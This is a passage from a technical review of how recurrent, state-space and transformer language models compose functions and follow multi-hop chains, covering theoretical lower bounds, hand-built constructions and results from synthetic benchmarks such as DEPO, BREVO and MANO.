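Siems and colleagues also analyse a more compact method, which stores the probability that each place holds each item. A print statement can write a new 1 into the table, which stops that entry from decaying. This works if print statements regularly cover all the items, but entries for an item that is never printed can still decay to zero. A print statement that shows the whole state resets every entry. The analysis covers only these two methods and does not prove that every linear recurrence must fail. Siems and colleagues did not train models on programs with hidden updates, so it remains unclear how much this problem matters in practice.

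### Gains on ordinary language tasks

Negative eigenvalues help little on ordinary text. Grazzi and colleagues trained language models of about 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without them. Allowing negative eigenvalues changed DeltaNet's average score on six standard benchmarks from 46.1 to 45.8 and Mamba's from 47.3 to 48.2. Perplexity on ordinary text was slightly worse. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues predicted code and mathematics somewhat better, where state tracking should matter most.

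At 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-3 averaged 56.4% on standard benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for Mamba-2, 55.8% for GDN and 55.4% for a transformer. Its lead over the other linear models is less than a point, and the rotation can account for only part of that because Mamba-3 also changes how inputs enter the state. Lahoti and colleagues note that complex numbers have generally not helped with language modelling, and that they added them to Mamba-3 specifically for state tracking. A variant that writes several inputs into the state at once, a change unrelated to rotation, brought a larger improvement, to 57.6%.

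In 7-billion-parameter models that combined attention with one of the two recurrent layers, perplexity was 0.4 to 0.5 points lower with M²RNN than with GDN. Mishra and colleagues think older non-linear networks did poorly on language mainly because their states were small, but a larger state cannot explain this gain, because M²RNN's recurrent layers had states only a third the size of GDN's. The comparison does not show whether the gain came from state tracking or from other differences between the two layers.

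The gains are probably small partly because ordinary text seldom requires a model to apply dozens of exact updates without a reminder of the current state. Siems and colleagues also call the gains modest and point to the hidden updates in real code. The benefit may be clearer in tasks that combine tracking with recall.

Developers of large models have so far disagreed about whether to include even the repair that adds the least computation, which is to allow negative eigenvalues. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 7 billion parameters whose GDN layers have them. It reports that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use GDN without negative eigenvalues, which means that the recurrent layers in those models cannot solve parity at every length on their own.

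## How many rules a stack of layers can chain: the proofs

In the function composition task, as Zubić and colleagues define it, the input gives a starting value a, a number from 1 to N, followed by K lookup tables f₁, f₂, …, f_K, one for each rule. Each table has N entries, which are also numbers from 1 to N. The model has to output f_K(…f₂(f₁(a))…). The input takes 1 + KN tokens.

Chaining the tables is hard because the right entry in each one depends on the value reached so far, and a layer's update cannot take that value from its own state.

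### One layer for each function

Zubić and colleagues avoid this by moving the current value up one layer at each lookup. For example, with N = 4, a = 2, f₁ = (3, 1, 4, 2) and f₂ = (2, 4, 1, 3), the first table turns 2 into 1, and the second turns 1 into 2. Their construction solves this example with three layers, each with a single number as its state.

Layer 1 stores the starting value 2. As the model reads the first table, layer 1 compares this number with the position of each entry. It outputs the entry if they match and 0 otherwise. Layer 2 adds up these outputs, so it holds 1 by the end of the table. During the second table, layer 1 passes its input on unchanged, layer 2 compares and layer 3 adds.

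| Token | Layer 1 state | Layer 1 output | Layer 2 state | Layer 2 output | Layer 3 state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| f₁(1) = 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₁(2) = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f₁(3) = 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f₁(4) = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂(1) = 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| f₂(2) = 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| f₂(3) = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| f₂(4) = 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

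Every state update here is linear. The comparison happens in the function that turns a layer's state into its output, and the result is available only to the layer above. Each function therefore requires one more layer, and K + 1 layers compose K functions. No number in the computation exceeds N, so 4 bits per number are enough for N = 4 and 11 bits for N = 1,000.

A single layer can also chain any number of functions if its state is large enough. The state holds two lists of N numbers, one for the current value and one for the next. With N = 4, a current value of 2 is stored as (0, 1, 0, 0). The token f₁(2) = 1 adds the second number of the current list to the first number of the next list, which makes the next list (1, 0, 0, 0). The other three entries of the table add 0. When the table ends, the next list replaces the current one. These steps are all linear in the state and depend only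 on the token. But the state needs 2N numbers, and the transition matrix has to copy one number in the state to another position, which Mamba's diagonal matrices cannot do.

### Why fewer layers need a larger state

Zubić and colleagues prove that a model with too few layers needs a large state. Their proof recasts the model's computation as a conversation among K people in a row. Each person holds one table, the first also holds the starting value, and together they try to work out what the model would output.

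Linear updates combine into a single linear update, so d² + d numbers describe the effect of a whole table on a state of d numbers. In the first round, each person computes this description for layer 1 and sends it to everyone further along the row. Each person then combines the descriptions they receive and applies the result to the model's initial state, which gives them the state of layer 1 at the start of their own table. From there they run layer 1 through their own tokens to get the inputs to layer 2.

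They repeat this for every layer, so a model with L layers becomes a conversation of L rounds. In each round, each person sends (d² + d)p bits, where each number takes p bits. After the last round, the last person has the model's answer.

Everyone speaks at the same time within a round, so nobody can use what the others are sending until the next round. The first person can compute f₁(a) immediately and send it in round 1. The second person then applies f₂ to it and sends the result to the third person in round 2. If messages are short, each round moves the current value one table further. To finish in fewer rounds, someone has to send information about many entries before knowing which one matters.

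Computer scientists study this difficulty as pointer chasing. *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off* gives the cleanest version.

This 2025 paper considers a reader who follows a trail through k tables of m entries each and can request any number of entries in each round. With k rounds, k requests are enough, because each entry gives the address of the next. To save a round, the reader has to request an entry without knowing its address, and only requesting the whole table guarantees getting it. Each round saved takes exactly m − 1 extra requests. With five tables of 1,000 entries, the trail takes 5 requests in five rounds, 1,004 in four rounds and 2,003 in three. The computer program Lean has verified the paper's proof.

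The proof about state-space models uses a version of the problem in which two people, Alice and Bob, exchange messages. Each holds a table of N entries. Starting from 1, they look up a number in Alice's table, look up the result in Bob's, and keep alternating for k steps. They have to decide whether the last number is odd or even. With k rounds of messages, they can tell each other the current number at each step, which takes about 80 bits for N = 1,000 and k = 8.

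*Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) describes Nisan and Wigderson's method for using one round fewer. Alice and Bob first send each other their entries at 10N/k randomly chosen positions. If the trail later reaches one of these positions, they already know the next step and can skip a round. With k = 100, each step has a one in ten chance of landing on such a position, so the trail almost certainly reaches one within 100 steps. Mao and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, because with k − 1 rounds Alice and Bob must exchange at least on the order of N/k + k bits to be right two thirds of the time.

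To apply this result, Zubić and colleagues let Alice play everyone in an odd-numbered seat of the row and Bob everyone in an even-numbered seat. Each seat holds its player's table. Once Bob has heard Alice's messages for round 1, he can work out his own messages for rounds 1 and 2 and send them together. Alice can then do the same for rounds 2 and 3. The L rounds of the row thus become L + 1 alternating messages, each at most K times as long as a message from one person in the row.

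If K = L + 3, Alice and Bob are using fewer rounds than there are steps in the trail, so they must exchange at least on the order of N/K bits in total. Dividing this among the L + 1 messages, and then among the people in each, gives

d²p ≥ constant × N / ((L + 1)K²)

which is of order N/L³. Any model with L layers that composes L + 3 functions must satisfy this, even if it can err a third of the time and write out steps after the input has ended.

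The gap of three functions comes from the method of proof. The construction shows that L layers with tiny states can compose L − 1 functions, and the lower bound starts at L + 3, so neither result settles the cases of L, L + 1 and L + 2 functions.

### What the bound means in numbers

Suppose N grows from 1,000 to 100,000 while the number of layers stays the same. If the precision also stays the same, the bound on d² grows a hundredfold, so the bound on d grows tenfold. If the precision instead grows in proportion to log N, the bound on d grows about eightfold. A model with four more layers could compose the same functions with one number per layer, and the size of that number would only have to rise from 11 bits to 18.

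The requirement is steeper for Mamba because its state matrices are diagonal. A diagonal matrix has at most d nonzero entries, so 2d numbers describe the effect of a whole table. Zubić and colleagues point out that the proof adapts to this case, with messages of about dp bits instead of d²p. When N grows a hundredfold, so does the bound on d.

These results describe growth and do not show that current models are too small. In the largest linear models of Allen-Zhu's recall study, each of the 32 blocks had a state of about a million numbers, or roughly 16 million bits at 16 bits per number. For 32 layers and 35 functions, (L + 1)K² is about 40,000. Ignoring the unknown constant, even the steeper version of the bound exceeds 16 million bits only when each table has hundreds of billions of entries.

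The bound is this weak for realistic sizes partly because the proof doesn't limit what a layer's output function can compute. A model whose state can hold all the tables could store them and compute the answer in one output function at the end. Thirty-five tables of 1,000 entries take about 350,000 bits, or 2% of such a state. A real layer's output function is far simpler, so a real model may fail long before it reaches the bound.

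It also remains open whether the true requirement for general matrices is d²p or something closer to dp, the size of the state. They differ because a state of several small numbers allows more kinds of update than one large number with the same total bits. Updating two 8-bit numbers takes six coefficients, or 48 bits, while updating one 16-bit number takes two coefficients, or 32 bits. But several small numbers cannot always replace a large one. A single 3-bit number can run through all eight of its values by adding 1 modulo 8, and Zubić and colleagues prove that no multiply-and-add update can make three separate bits do the same.

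### The single-layer result

In *Limits of Deep Learning*, Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024) proved an earlier theorem about one layer composing two functions. The input gives a value x, then a table for g, then a table for f, and ends with a request for f(g(x)). For example, if g gives each person's father and f gives each person's birthday, the answer is the birthday of x's father.

Here the conversation has three people. Grace holds the table for g, Faye holds the table for f, and Xavier has to answer. Grace sends Xavier the state of the layer after her table, and Faye sends him the d² + d numbers that describe how her table changes the state. Faye doesn't know g(x), so she cannot tell which of her entries Xavier needs. A lemma from *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) implies that Xavier can answer reliably only if Faye sends about n log₂ n bits, enough for her whole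 table of n entries. If her message is R bits too short and f is random, he answers wrongly with probability at least R / (3n log₂ n).

With n = 1,000, the whole table takes about 9,970 bits. A layer whose state holds 17 numbers of 16 bits each gives Faye a message of 4,896 bits, so the layer must get at least about 17% of the answers wrong. With 25 numbers, the message is longer than the table, and the theorem no longer rules out a perfect score.

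The later theorem does not imply the result for one layer and two functions, because with one layer it applies only to four or more functions. The 2024 paper also conjectured that no fixed number of layers could handle long chains. The later theorem supports this for any chain with at least three more functions than the model has layers, if the state stays small as the tables grow. The construction shows that adding layers does help up to that limit.

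### How attention can double its reach with each layer

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* also proves that a single transformer layer cannot compose two functions when their tables have more entries than the layer has parameters. But with more layers, attention can follow some chains in far fewer layers than there are hops.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study a task in which each token points to the token that followed its previous occurrence. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last token is a. The previous a was followed by b, so the answer after one hop is b. The b before that one was followed by c, so the answer after two hops is c.

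Their transformer follows k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It has one attention head per layer, and its vector length does not grow with the input. In layer 1, every position copies the token before it. In layer 2, every position uses these copies to find the position one hop away.

From then on, each layer doubles the length of the jumps. Suppose position 40 points to position 31, and position 31 points to position 18. In layer 3, position 40 copies the pointer stored at position 31, so it now points two hops ahead, to position 18. All other positions do the same in parallel. Layer 4 joins pairs of two-hop jumps into four-hop jumps, and layer 5 produces eight-hop jumps. For 13 hops, the model combines jumps of 8, 4 and 1. Sixteen hops take 6 layers, and a thousand take 11.

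Sanford and colleagues also found that transformers can learn this method through training. They trained transformers with two to six layers to follow up to 16 hops in sequences of 100 tokens with four different symbols. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8, and six for all 16. The trained models' attention patterns closely matched the intermediate jumps in the construction. Some models had more than negligible accuracy beyond these limits. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) offers a possible explanation based on how far information can travel through a transformer's layers.

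Sanford and colleagues prove that transformers of moderate size cannot do much better than logarithmic depth, assuming a widely used conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture is that many computers with limited memory need a number of communication rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of half the size.

For recurrent models on the same task, they prove that a model with fewer than k layers needs a state of at least on the order of N/k⁶ bits, where N is now the length of the input. The result covers both Mamba and classical recurrent networks with non-linear updates. The proof again uses k people in a row, but each passes on only the state, and each layer corresponds to one pass along the row. A similar limit applies to transformers with a common form of linear attention, which also compress what they have read into a summary of fixed size.

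### Input order in the comparison

For the inputs in the proof, k recurrent layers are not enough, though the theorem might suggest they are. Those inputs list the links in reverse order of use, so the first hop's links come last. With a million tokens and ten hops, about 50,000 values could be the result of the first hop. The model must have recorded where each of them leads before the last tenth of the input arrives. If there are two possible endings, this takes about 50,000 bits in total across all layers, however many there are. The bound N/k⁶ gives only one bit here, so simple counting gives the stronger limit.

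Function composition, as Zubić and colleagues define it, is much easier for a recurrent model than k-hop lookup, because the starting value comes first and the tables follow in the order they are used. The number of layers each kind of model needs therefore can't be compared directly between the two tasks. Attention provably needs fewer layers for k-hop lookup, partly because it can work backwards through links that a recurrent model has already had to compress.

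Even attention cannot always combine links in advance. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, designed a task in which each lookup after the first also needs a piece of information from the question. The input starts with the table for the last lookup and ends with the question, so a position in an early table has no access to the question and cannot join two lookups. Only the end of the input has all the information, and it can make one lookup per layer.

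They prove that a small transformer with L + 1 layers can compose L functions in this task, while one with L layers must grow in size as a power of the input length. Unlike the logarithmic limit of Sanford and colleagues, this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture. If every token could also attend to later tokens, as in an encoder, information from the question could reach every table, and a number of layers proportional to log L would be enough.

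As with the bound for state-space models, the numbers are far from practical sizes. Chen and colleagues show that the model fails if the number of attention heads times the length of each head's vectors times the bits per number is at most n^(2^(−4L)). For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so for an input of a million tokens the limit is about 1.06, which any real transformer exceeds.

Still, the two theorems distinguish chains that earlier results on circuits treat alike, since state-space models and transformers of fixed depth both lie in TC⁰. Attention can follow k hops with about log k layers if each link is self-contained. If each link depends on something that comes later, a transformer needs about one layer per link. A state-space model needs about one layer per link even when the links come in a convenient order.

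### Training, Mamba's form and other tasks

The construction for state-space models proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Its output function compares a stored number with a position exactly, which Zubić and colleagues say may be hard to learn from data. They did not train models on the task. For transformers, the experiments on k-hop lookup give some evidence that training can find the short method.

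The lower bound applies to Mamba because Mamba's update is a special case of the one in the proof. The construction does not automatically apply to Mamba, because it lets the update depend on the token's position in any way and allows any output function, whereas Mamba computes its step sizes and matrices with fixed, fairly simple functions of the input. The hand-built Mamba layer for recall shows that one layer can match a key and return its value, but not that a stack of such layers can use each result as the key for the next lookup.

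The construction also depends on the input order. If f₂ comes before f₁ in the small example, layer 2 has no value to compare with the entries of f₂ as it reads them. The model then has to store all of f₂, as it does in a recall task when the question follows the table.

Many reasoning tasks do not come as complete tables, and Zubić and colleagues warn against extending their bound to every problem with several steps. Any step of a computation can be written as a table, but for a program with 20 bits of working memory, which has about a million possible states, that table would have about a million entries. The bound carries over only if a problem can be converted to tables without such an increase in size and without changing the order of the input. Scrambled lists such as the LEGO clauses have links in no particular order, and none of these theorems gives the number of recurrent layers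 they require.

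## How many rules trained models chain without writing the steps down

According to the proofs, a stack of a dozen recurrent layers could follow roughly a dozen links, and working models carry far more state than the lower bounds require. How many links trained models actually follow has to be measured by experiment. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained small models from scratch on five artificial tasks, each testing a single skill. One measures how many facts a model can store in its weights, and another measures how well it learns an ambiguous grammar. The other three, DEPO, BREVO and MANO, require the model to chain rules without writing the steps down.

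### DEPO, BREVO and MANO

In DEPO, the input lists the links of one cycle in random order, followed by up to ten questions about it. Suppose the links are D→B, A→C, B→A and C→D, and the question is which item comes three links after A. A leads to C, C to D, and D to B, so the answer is B. Because any item can be the starting point and the questions come last, a recurrent model has to keep all the links in its state.

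The task has two versions. In DEPO1, names are one or two tokens long, the largest tables have 225, 300 or 375 links, and questions need up to 8 hops. In DEPO2, names are five to seven tokens long and use an alphabet of four symbols, so many look alike. Its largest tables have 75, 100 or 125 links, and questions need up to 16 hops.

BREVO replaces the cycle with a branching graph. A link x→y means that y depends on x, and the model must list everything the queried item depends on, with each item after its own dependencies. Given a→c, b→c, c→e and d→f, the answer for e is a, b, c. The order b, a, c is also correct, but a list that starts with c or includes d is wrong, and wrong answers earn no partial credit.

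Although the answer is several tokens long, the model has little room to reason as it writes. To choose the first item, the model must already know which items belong in the list and which of them depend on nothing else. Allen-Zhu cites earlier work in which models worked out the complete order before producing the first token. The largest graphs have 70 to 110 items with one-token names, or 30 to 50 items with longer names.

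For MANO's nested arithmetic modulo 23, the model has to learn tables with 3 × 23 × 23 = 1,587 entries in all. The longest expressions have 10, 13 or 16 operations, so an input has at most 33 numbers and operators.

### How the models trained

Allen-Zhu used models with 8 or 12 layers and a width of 512 or 768, which gives about 25 to 85 million parameters. The linear models (GLA, Mamba-2 and GDN) had as many parameters per block as the transformers. Mamba-2 alternated its recurrent layers with feed-forward networks, as in the later, larger study of recall.

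Every architecture trained on the same stream of newly generated examples. Small tables and graphs appeared more often than large ones, and each number of hops was equally common in DEPO, so the models could learn short chains before long ones. Training for the largest DEPO2 tables used about 39 billion tokens. The tests used only the largest tables, graphs and expressions. Each score is the best across four learning rates and, for MANO, two random seeds.

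Because all models had the same limited training, a low score does not prove that an architecture cannot learn the task. Allen-Zhu interprets the results as differences in how quickly models acquire a skill. Chance also affects the scores, especially on MANO, where a smaller model sometimes beat a larger one even after eight runs each.

### Results with Canon layers in every model

Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to every model before comparing them. Comparing the standard designs would be unfair, because Mamba-2 and GDN contain a short convolution and the transformer and the original GLA do not. A standard 12-layer transformer scored close to zero on four-hop questions on DEPO1 and failed completely on DEPO2. With Canon layers, it answered more than half of the eight-hop questions on DEPO1 and reached high accuracy at 16 hops on DEPO2.

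| Task | Transformer | GDN | GLA | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPO1, up to 8 hops | 8 hops | About 4 hops | About 4 hops | About 4 hops |
| DEPO2, up to 16 hops | 16 hops | About 4 hops | About 4 hops | About 4 hops |
| BREVO | Close to the best | Best, by a small margin | Close to the best | Behind |
| MANO | Level with the best | Level with the best | Behind | Level with the best |

The four-hop figure for the linear models comes from an easier version of DEPO, in which training and test questions needed at most four hops. The linear models produced meaningful results only on this version. The transformers were trained on questions of up to 8 or 16 hops, so the true gap may be somewhat wider than the table shows.

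The transformers' advantage on DEPO did not depend on positional encoding. With Canon layers, a transformer without positional encoding did about as well as those with it, although without Canon layers it had scored close to zero on every task.

A 12-layer model that looked up one link per layer could follow at most 12 links, so the transformers that answered 16-hop questions presumably combined some links in advance. Allen-Zhu mentions preliminary probing in which models processed the permutation before the first question arrived, but does not publish the details. This early processing fits the proofs that attention can join links in parallel. The linear models managed only about four hops, far fewer than one lookup per layer would allow, so their number of layers does not explain the failure.

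Mamba-2 matched the transformers on MANO, where a 16-operation expression requires many dependent steps. It can therefore apply one learned rule to the result of another when the rules are in its weights. It has trouble on DEPO, where the rules are in the input and it must also retrieve each one from its state.

BREVO also requires retrieval, and GDN and GLA do well on it, but its chains are short. Allen-Zhu breaks the scores down by the depth of the graph below the queried item, from one level to five, so a model that can follow about four links can answer many of the questions. The number of layers also matters. On graphs of 110 items, a standard transformer with 12 layers and a width of 512 solved 40% of the problems, while one with 8 layers and a width of 768 solved 10%, despite having 50% more parameters. On graphs five levels deep, the 8-layer model solved 3%, and adding Canon layers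 raised this to 35%.

### Errors that compound with each hop

Allen-Zhu attributes the linear models' failure on DEPO to errors in storing and retrieving the links. Transformers with Canon layers quickly became almost perfect on questions that needed one or two hops, while the linear models struggled to reach 99% even after long training. An error at one hop makes every later hop start from the wrong place. If each hop succeeds 95% of the time and errors are independent, a model correctly answers 81% of four-hop questions, 66% of eight-hop questions and 44% of 16-hop questions.

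The state is large enough to hold the table. For 225 items, recording which one follows which takes 225 × log₂ 225, or about 1,760 bits. Each name in DEPO1 is one of about 2,500 possibilities, so storing the 225 names takes roughly 2,500 more bits. A Mamba-2 layer of width 768 carries 128 × 768 = 98,304 numbers from one token to the next. At 16 bits each, that is about 1.6 million bits, or several hundred times what the table needs. Allen-Zhu also found that a single Mamba-2 layer does well on DEPO when every question needs just one hop.

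As in the recall test, overlapping keys make errors more likely than the size of the state suggests. In these models a key has 64 numbers, while the smallest of the three DEPO1 tables has 225 entries. Two random keys typically overlap by about an eighth, so a lookup would return the right value plus a small amount of each of the other 224. The right value would usually still be the strongest, but a later layer would have to learn to pick it out reliably.

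Independent errors cannot be the whole explanation, however. A model with 98% accuracy per hop would still answer about 85% of eight-hop questions correctly, and its score would fall to 10% only if each hop succeeded about 75% of the time. Inside a model, the result of a hop is a vector that may only approximate the right name. At the end of a one-hop question, the model chooses the most likely token, which removes the imprecision. In a longer chain, the next lookup may start from the imprecise vector, so an error too small to change a one-hop answer can cause a wrong lookup later.

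The models learned DEPO in order of length, starting with one-hop questions, then two-hop questions and so on. A model that has not mastered two-hop questions is poorly prepared to learn three-hop ones. Slow learning of retrieval can therefore delay the learning of longer chains much more than its direct effect on accuracy would suggest.

### A two-hop question in plain English

The compounding explanation can be tested on models trained on ordinary text. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu tested the models from the 64 matched training runs on the two-hop birth-year question, in which Ann's birth year is given and Bob was born in the same year. Without filler, the prompt is about 100 tokens long, and guessing is right 33.3% of the time.

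This task is easy to follow in one pass, because the birth years always come before the statements that refer to them. When a model reads that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, it could look up Ann's year and store it under Bob's name. Answering the question would then take only one-hop recall. The model could also keep all six statements and make both lookups at the end.

Almost no model did either reliably. At 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, every transformer and linear model scored within five percentage points of chance. At 8 billion, the linear models still scored in that range, while the transformers reached about 50%. A model would get this score if it answered a quarter of the questions correctly and guessed on the rest, or if it ruled out one of the three years on each question and guessed between the other two. With 500 tokens of filler, most of the transformers' advantage disappeared.

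Compounding errors cannot explain this failure. Without filler, every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-hop version of the question, and two independent lookups at that rate would both succeed about 98% of the time. The models could find a stated year, but they had not learned to use the result of one lookup to start another. The transformers had the same problem, even though attention gave them access to every earlier token.

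The wording probably did not cause the low accuracy either. Allen-Zhu tried prompts with three worked examples, other question formats, and facts such as cities and college names, and accuracy stayed near chance. Hybrid models, which Allen-Zhu trained separately, were also unreliable.

The difference from DEPO is most likely due to the training data. In DEPO, models train on chains of every length for billions of tokens, while ordinary web text rarely requires them to make two lookups in a row without writing anything down. Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in pretraining, but the 64 runs did not test this. The birth-year results also cannot show whether the DEPO ranking holds for ordinary language, because almost all the models failed. The 8-billion-parameter transformers have an advantage, as in DEPO, but it is small and fragile.

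### What the short convolution contributes

When Allen-Zhu removed Mamba-2's short convolution, its scores on the synthetic tasks fell to the level of GLA without a convolution. The same happened in 1.3-billion-parameter language models trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. Allen-Zhu concludes that the convolution contributes more to Mamba-2's performance than the state-space recurrence does.

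Mamba-2 and GLA both have a recurrent state that carries information across the input, so the experiment shows that Mamba-2's particular update adds little to GLA's, not that a model could do without a state. A convolution over four tokens reaches three tokens back, so twelve layers with one each would reach only 36. A DEPO table is hundreds of tokens long, so the model must carry the links through its recurrent state.

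Adding Canon layers to GLA took it from one hop to four on DEPO, let it handle graphs about twice as large on BREVO, and more than doubled the length of the expressions it could evaluate on MANO. It then matched or beat Mamba-2 on most tasks. GDN depended less on its convolution. Without it, GDN did about as well as before on DEPO and BREVO but lost its ability on MANO and the grammar task. The delta rule may therefore already do part of what the convolution does when a model retrieves facts from its input.

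Joining a key to its value explains only part of the benefit of Canon layers. In DEPO2, a single link takes 10 to 14 tokens, far more than one convolution covers, yet Canon layers helped the transformers greatly. Putting them in the first block alone recovered only a small part of the gain. In some runs, Canon layers made no difference on one-hop questions but greatly improved results on those with 2 to 16 hops.

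Allen-Zhu explains this by how models learn long chains. If a model has learned to follow three hops, freezing its layers and training new ones on top to follow a fourth fails in practice, even though the larger network could represent the solution. The frozen layers kept only what three-hop questions required, and the fourth hop may depend on details they discarded, so the lower layers need to keep changing while the upper ones learn.

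In a language model, some of the details for a later hop must also be present at earlier tokens, so the training signal has to travel back through the sequence and down through the layers. Attention can carry it, but only after the model has learned which tokens to attend to. A Canon layer connects neighbouring tokens directly from the start. Allen-Zhu says this speeds up learning, and expects that a standard transformer could reach similar accuracy with enough training.

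### When the convolution hides the original tokens

The convolution can also make a task harder. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, studied this with two tasks for small Mamba models. The first combines rules. An input of eight tokens contains a number followed by two rule tokens, and the rest is filler. The four rules are:

- rule 1 adds 5
- rule 2 adds 1
- rule 3 subtracts 2
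- rule 4 subtracts 8

The model has to apply both rules to the number. For 50 followed by rules 1 and 2, the answer is 56. The exception is rule 3 followed by rule 4, which subtracts 6 instead of 10. Chen and colleagues left the reverse pair, 4 followed by 3, out of training and then tested the models on it. Given 50 and this pair, a model that applies each rule in turn answers 40, while a model that treats the pair like the exception answers 44.

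When its weights started small, Mamba strongly favoured the composed answer, 40, with almost any number of layers. With large starting weights, it learned neither answer. Transformers can learn either one, depending on their starting weights.

Mamba applied two rules to a pair it had never seen, but the recurrence contributed almost nothing to this result. When Chen and colleagues blocked the state-space layer from passing any information about the number or the rules to later tokens, the answers hardly changed. They then replaced the convolution's output at the later tokens with its output from an otherwise identical sequence containing the pair 4, 3, and the answers for nearly every other pair changed to the answer for 4, 3. The convolution could gather the number and both rules because they were next to each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about chaining rules that are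 far apart.

Mamba's preference for the composed answer came from the weights in its convolution. A convolution gives each of the four tokens in its window its own weight, so reversing the tokens changes the result. For example, if each token is a single number and the weights are 1, 2 and 4, the sequence 1, 2, 3 gives 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 and the sequence 3, 2, 1 gives 3 + 4 + 4 = 11. When Chen and colleagues set all the weights to 1, both orders of a pair gave the same sum, and Mamba switched to the mirror-image answer. When they added a convolution to a transformer, it began to favour the composed answer.

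This sensitivity to order becomes a serious weakness in their other task. The input lists five different orderings of the same three numbers, such as 28, 92, 37 and 92, 28, 37, and ends with one of them reversed. The model has to find the original in the list, so for 37, 92, 28 the answer is the position of 28, 92, 37. Filler separates the reversed ordering from the list, so the convolutions alone cannot connect them.

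Mamba reached 100% accuracy on the training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones, with two to five layers and at nearly every initialization scale. Transformers solved the task with two layers. Making the convolution weights equal would not have helped, because all five orderings would have produced the same sum.

Chen and colleagues gave the state-space layer a path around the convolution, so that it received the original tokens as well as the ones the convolution had blended, and added position information. The modified two-layer Mamba solved the task and in some settings did better than the transformer. The recurrence can therefore perform the matching when it gets usable input.

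Canon layers contain a similar path, since they add the neighbouring tokens to the current one. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, linear models that kept the original token did better on the grammar task and on BREVO with one-token names, but those that replaced it did better on MANO. Chen and colleagues' models were all small and used only synthetic data, so the results do not show whether the weakness persists in large language models.

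### Adding depth by reusing layers

A model that fails because it cannot apply enough steps in a row may need more depth but not more parameters. Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CHASE* by running the same stack of Mamba-2 layers several times. Each pass takes the previous pass's output as input and has its own recurrent state, so four layers run six times need about as much computation and state as 24 separate layers, with a sixth as many layer parameters.

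The experiments used MANO with a maximum of 10, 16 or 24 operations and tested the models only on the longest expressions. The table gives percent accuracy. Random guessing among the 23 possible answers would score about 4%.

| Layers | Passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 55.60 | 12.85 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 99.21 | 99.61 | 99.35 |
| 6 | 1 | 86.33 | 18.35 | 8.00 |
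| 6 | 4 | 97.90 | 82.42 | 59.85 |
| 12 | 1 | 92.97 | 59.70 | 22.70 |
| 12 | 2 | 95.70 | 82.03 | 38.40 |
| 24 | 1 | 96.10 | 89.45 | 37.45 |

The models in the second, fourth, sixth and last rows all apply 24 layers in sequence, so depth alone cannot explain why accuracy on the longest expressions ranges from 37% to 99%. Sharing the layers also matters, plausibly because nested expressions need the same arithmetic tables at every level. Separate layers may each have to learn those tables, whereas a repeated stack can learn them once and use them on every pass. Yu and colleagues describe the benefit more generally, as a better built-in preference for this kind of task.

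The benefit carried over only partly to ordinary text. After training on 100 billion tokens, a 6-layer Mamba-2 language model had a perplexity of 21.96 with one pass through its layers and 19.98 with four. A model with 24 separate layers reached 16.15. Predicting text depends on many facts and patterns, and extra passes do not give a model more parameters to store them.

Yu and colleagues also tried to save computation by letting easy tokens skip the later passes. In a recurrent model, a skipped token does not update the states of those passes, so later tokens read incomplete states. In a model with 370 million parameters, this raised perplexity from about 12 to nearly 600 in the worst case. After further training with the same gaps in the states, the model ran about half of the passes, and its perplexity stayed within 3% to 4% of the value for full computation.

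### Why the hop limit depends on the task

In the same study, plain Mamba-2 follows one chain much further than four hops. The chain comes from a lookup task that Sanford and colleagues used for transformers, in which each token points to whatever followed its previous occurrence. The sequences had 256 tokens and only four different symbols, so guessing is right about 25% of the time. The table gives percent accuracy for models that run each layer once.

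| Mamba-2 layers | 16 hops | 32 hops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.32 | 41.08 |
| 2 | 63.51 | 67.22 |
| 3 | 87.18 | 77.38 |
| 4 | 97.99 | 89.39 |
| 6 | 99.81 | 99.38 |
| 12 | 99.95 | 99.87 |

Six layers were enough to chain 32 hops, far more than one hop per layer. A single layer run 12 times also reached 99.89% accuracy at 32 hops. These results don't conflict with the proof that recurrent models with fewer layers than hops need a larger state, because the minimum state size it gives is tiny at this length.

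The task has a shortcut that suits a model reading from left to right, because every link points back to information that has already arrived. For each symbol, a program can keep a list of the answers after one hop, two hops and so on, in case that symbol comes next. Suppose c arrives just after b. If b came next, one hop would lead to c, and the remaining hops would continue from c. The program therefore replaces the list for b with c followed by the first 31 entries of the list for c. Four lists of 32 symbols take 256 bits, and each new token requires one such update, however many hops the question involves.

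A single Mamba-2 layer cannot copy one part of its state into another in this way, so the trained models must use some other method that takes several layers. But the program shows why the number of hops alone is a poor measure of difficulty. In DEPO, a link often leads to another that the model has not read yet, and a question can start from any of up to 375 items. No small set of prepared answers covers those questions, so the model has to keep the table and follow the links once the question arrives.

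## Chaining rules with written intermediate steps

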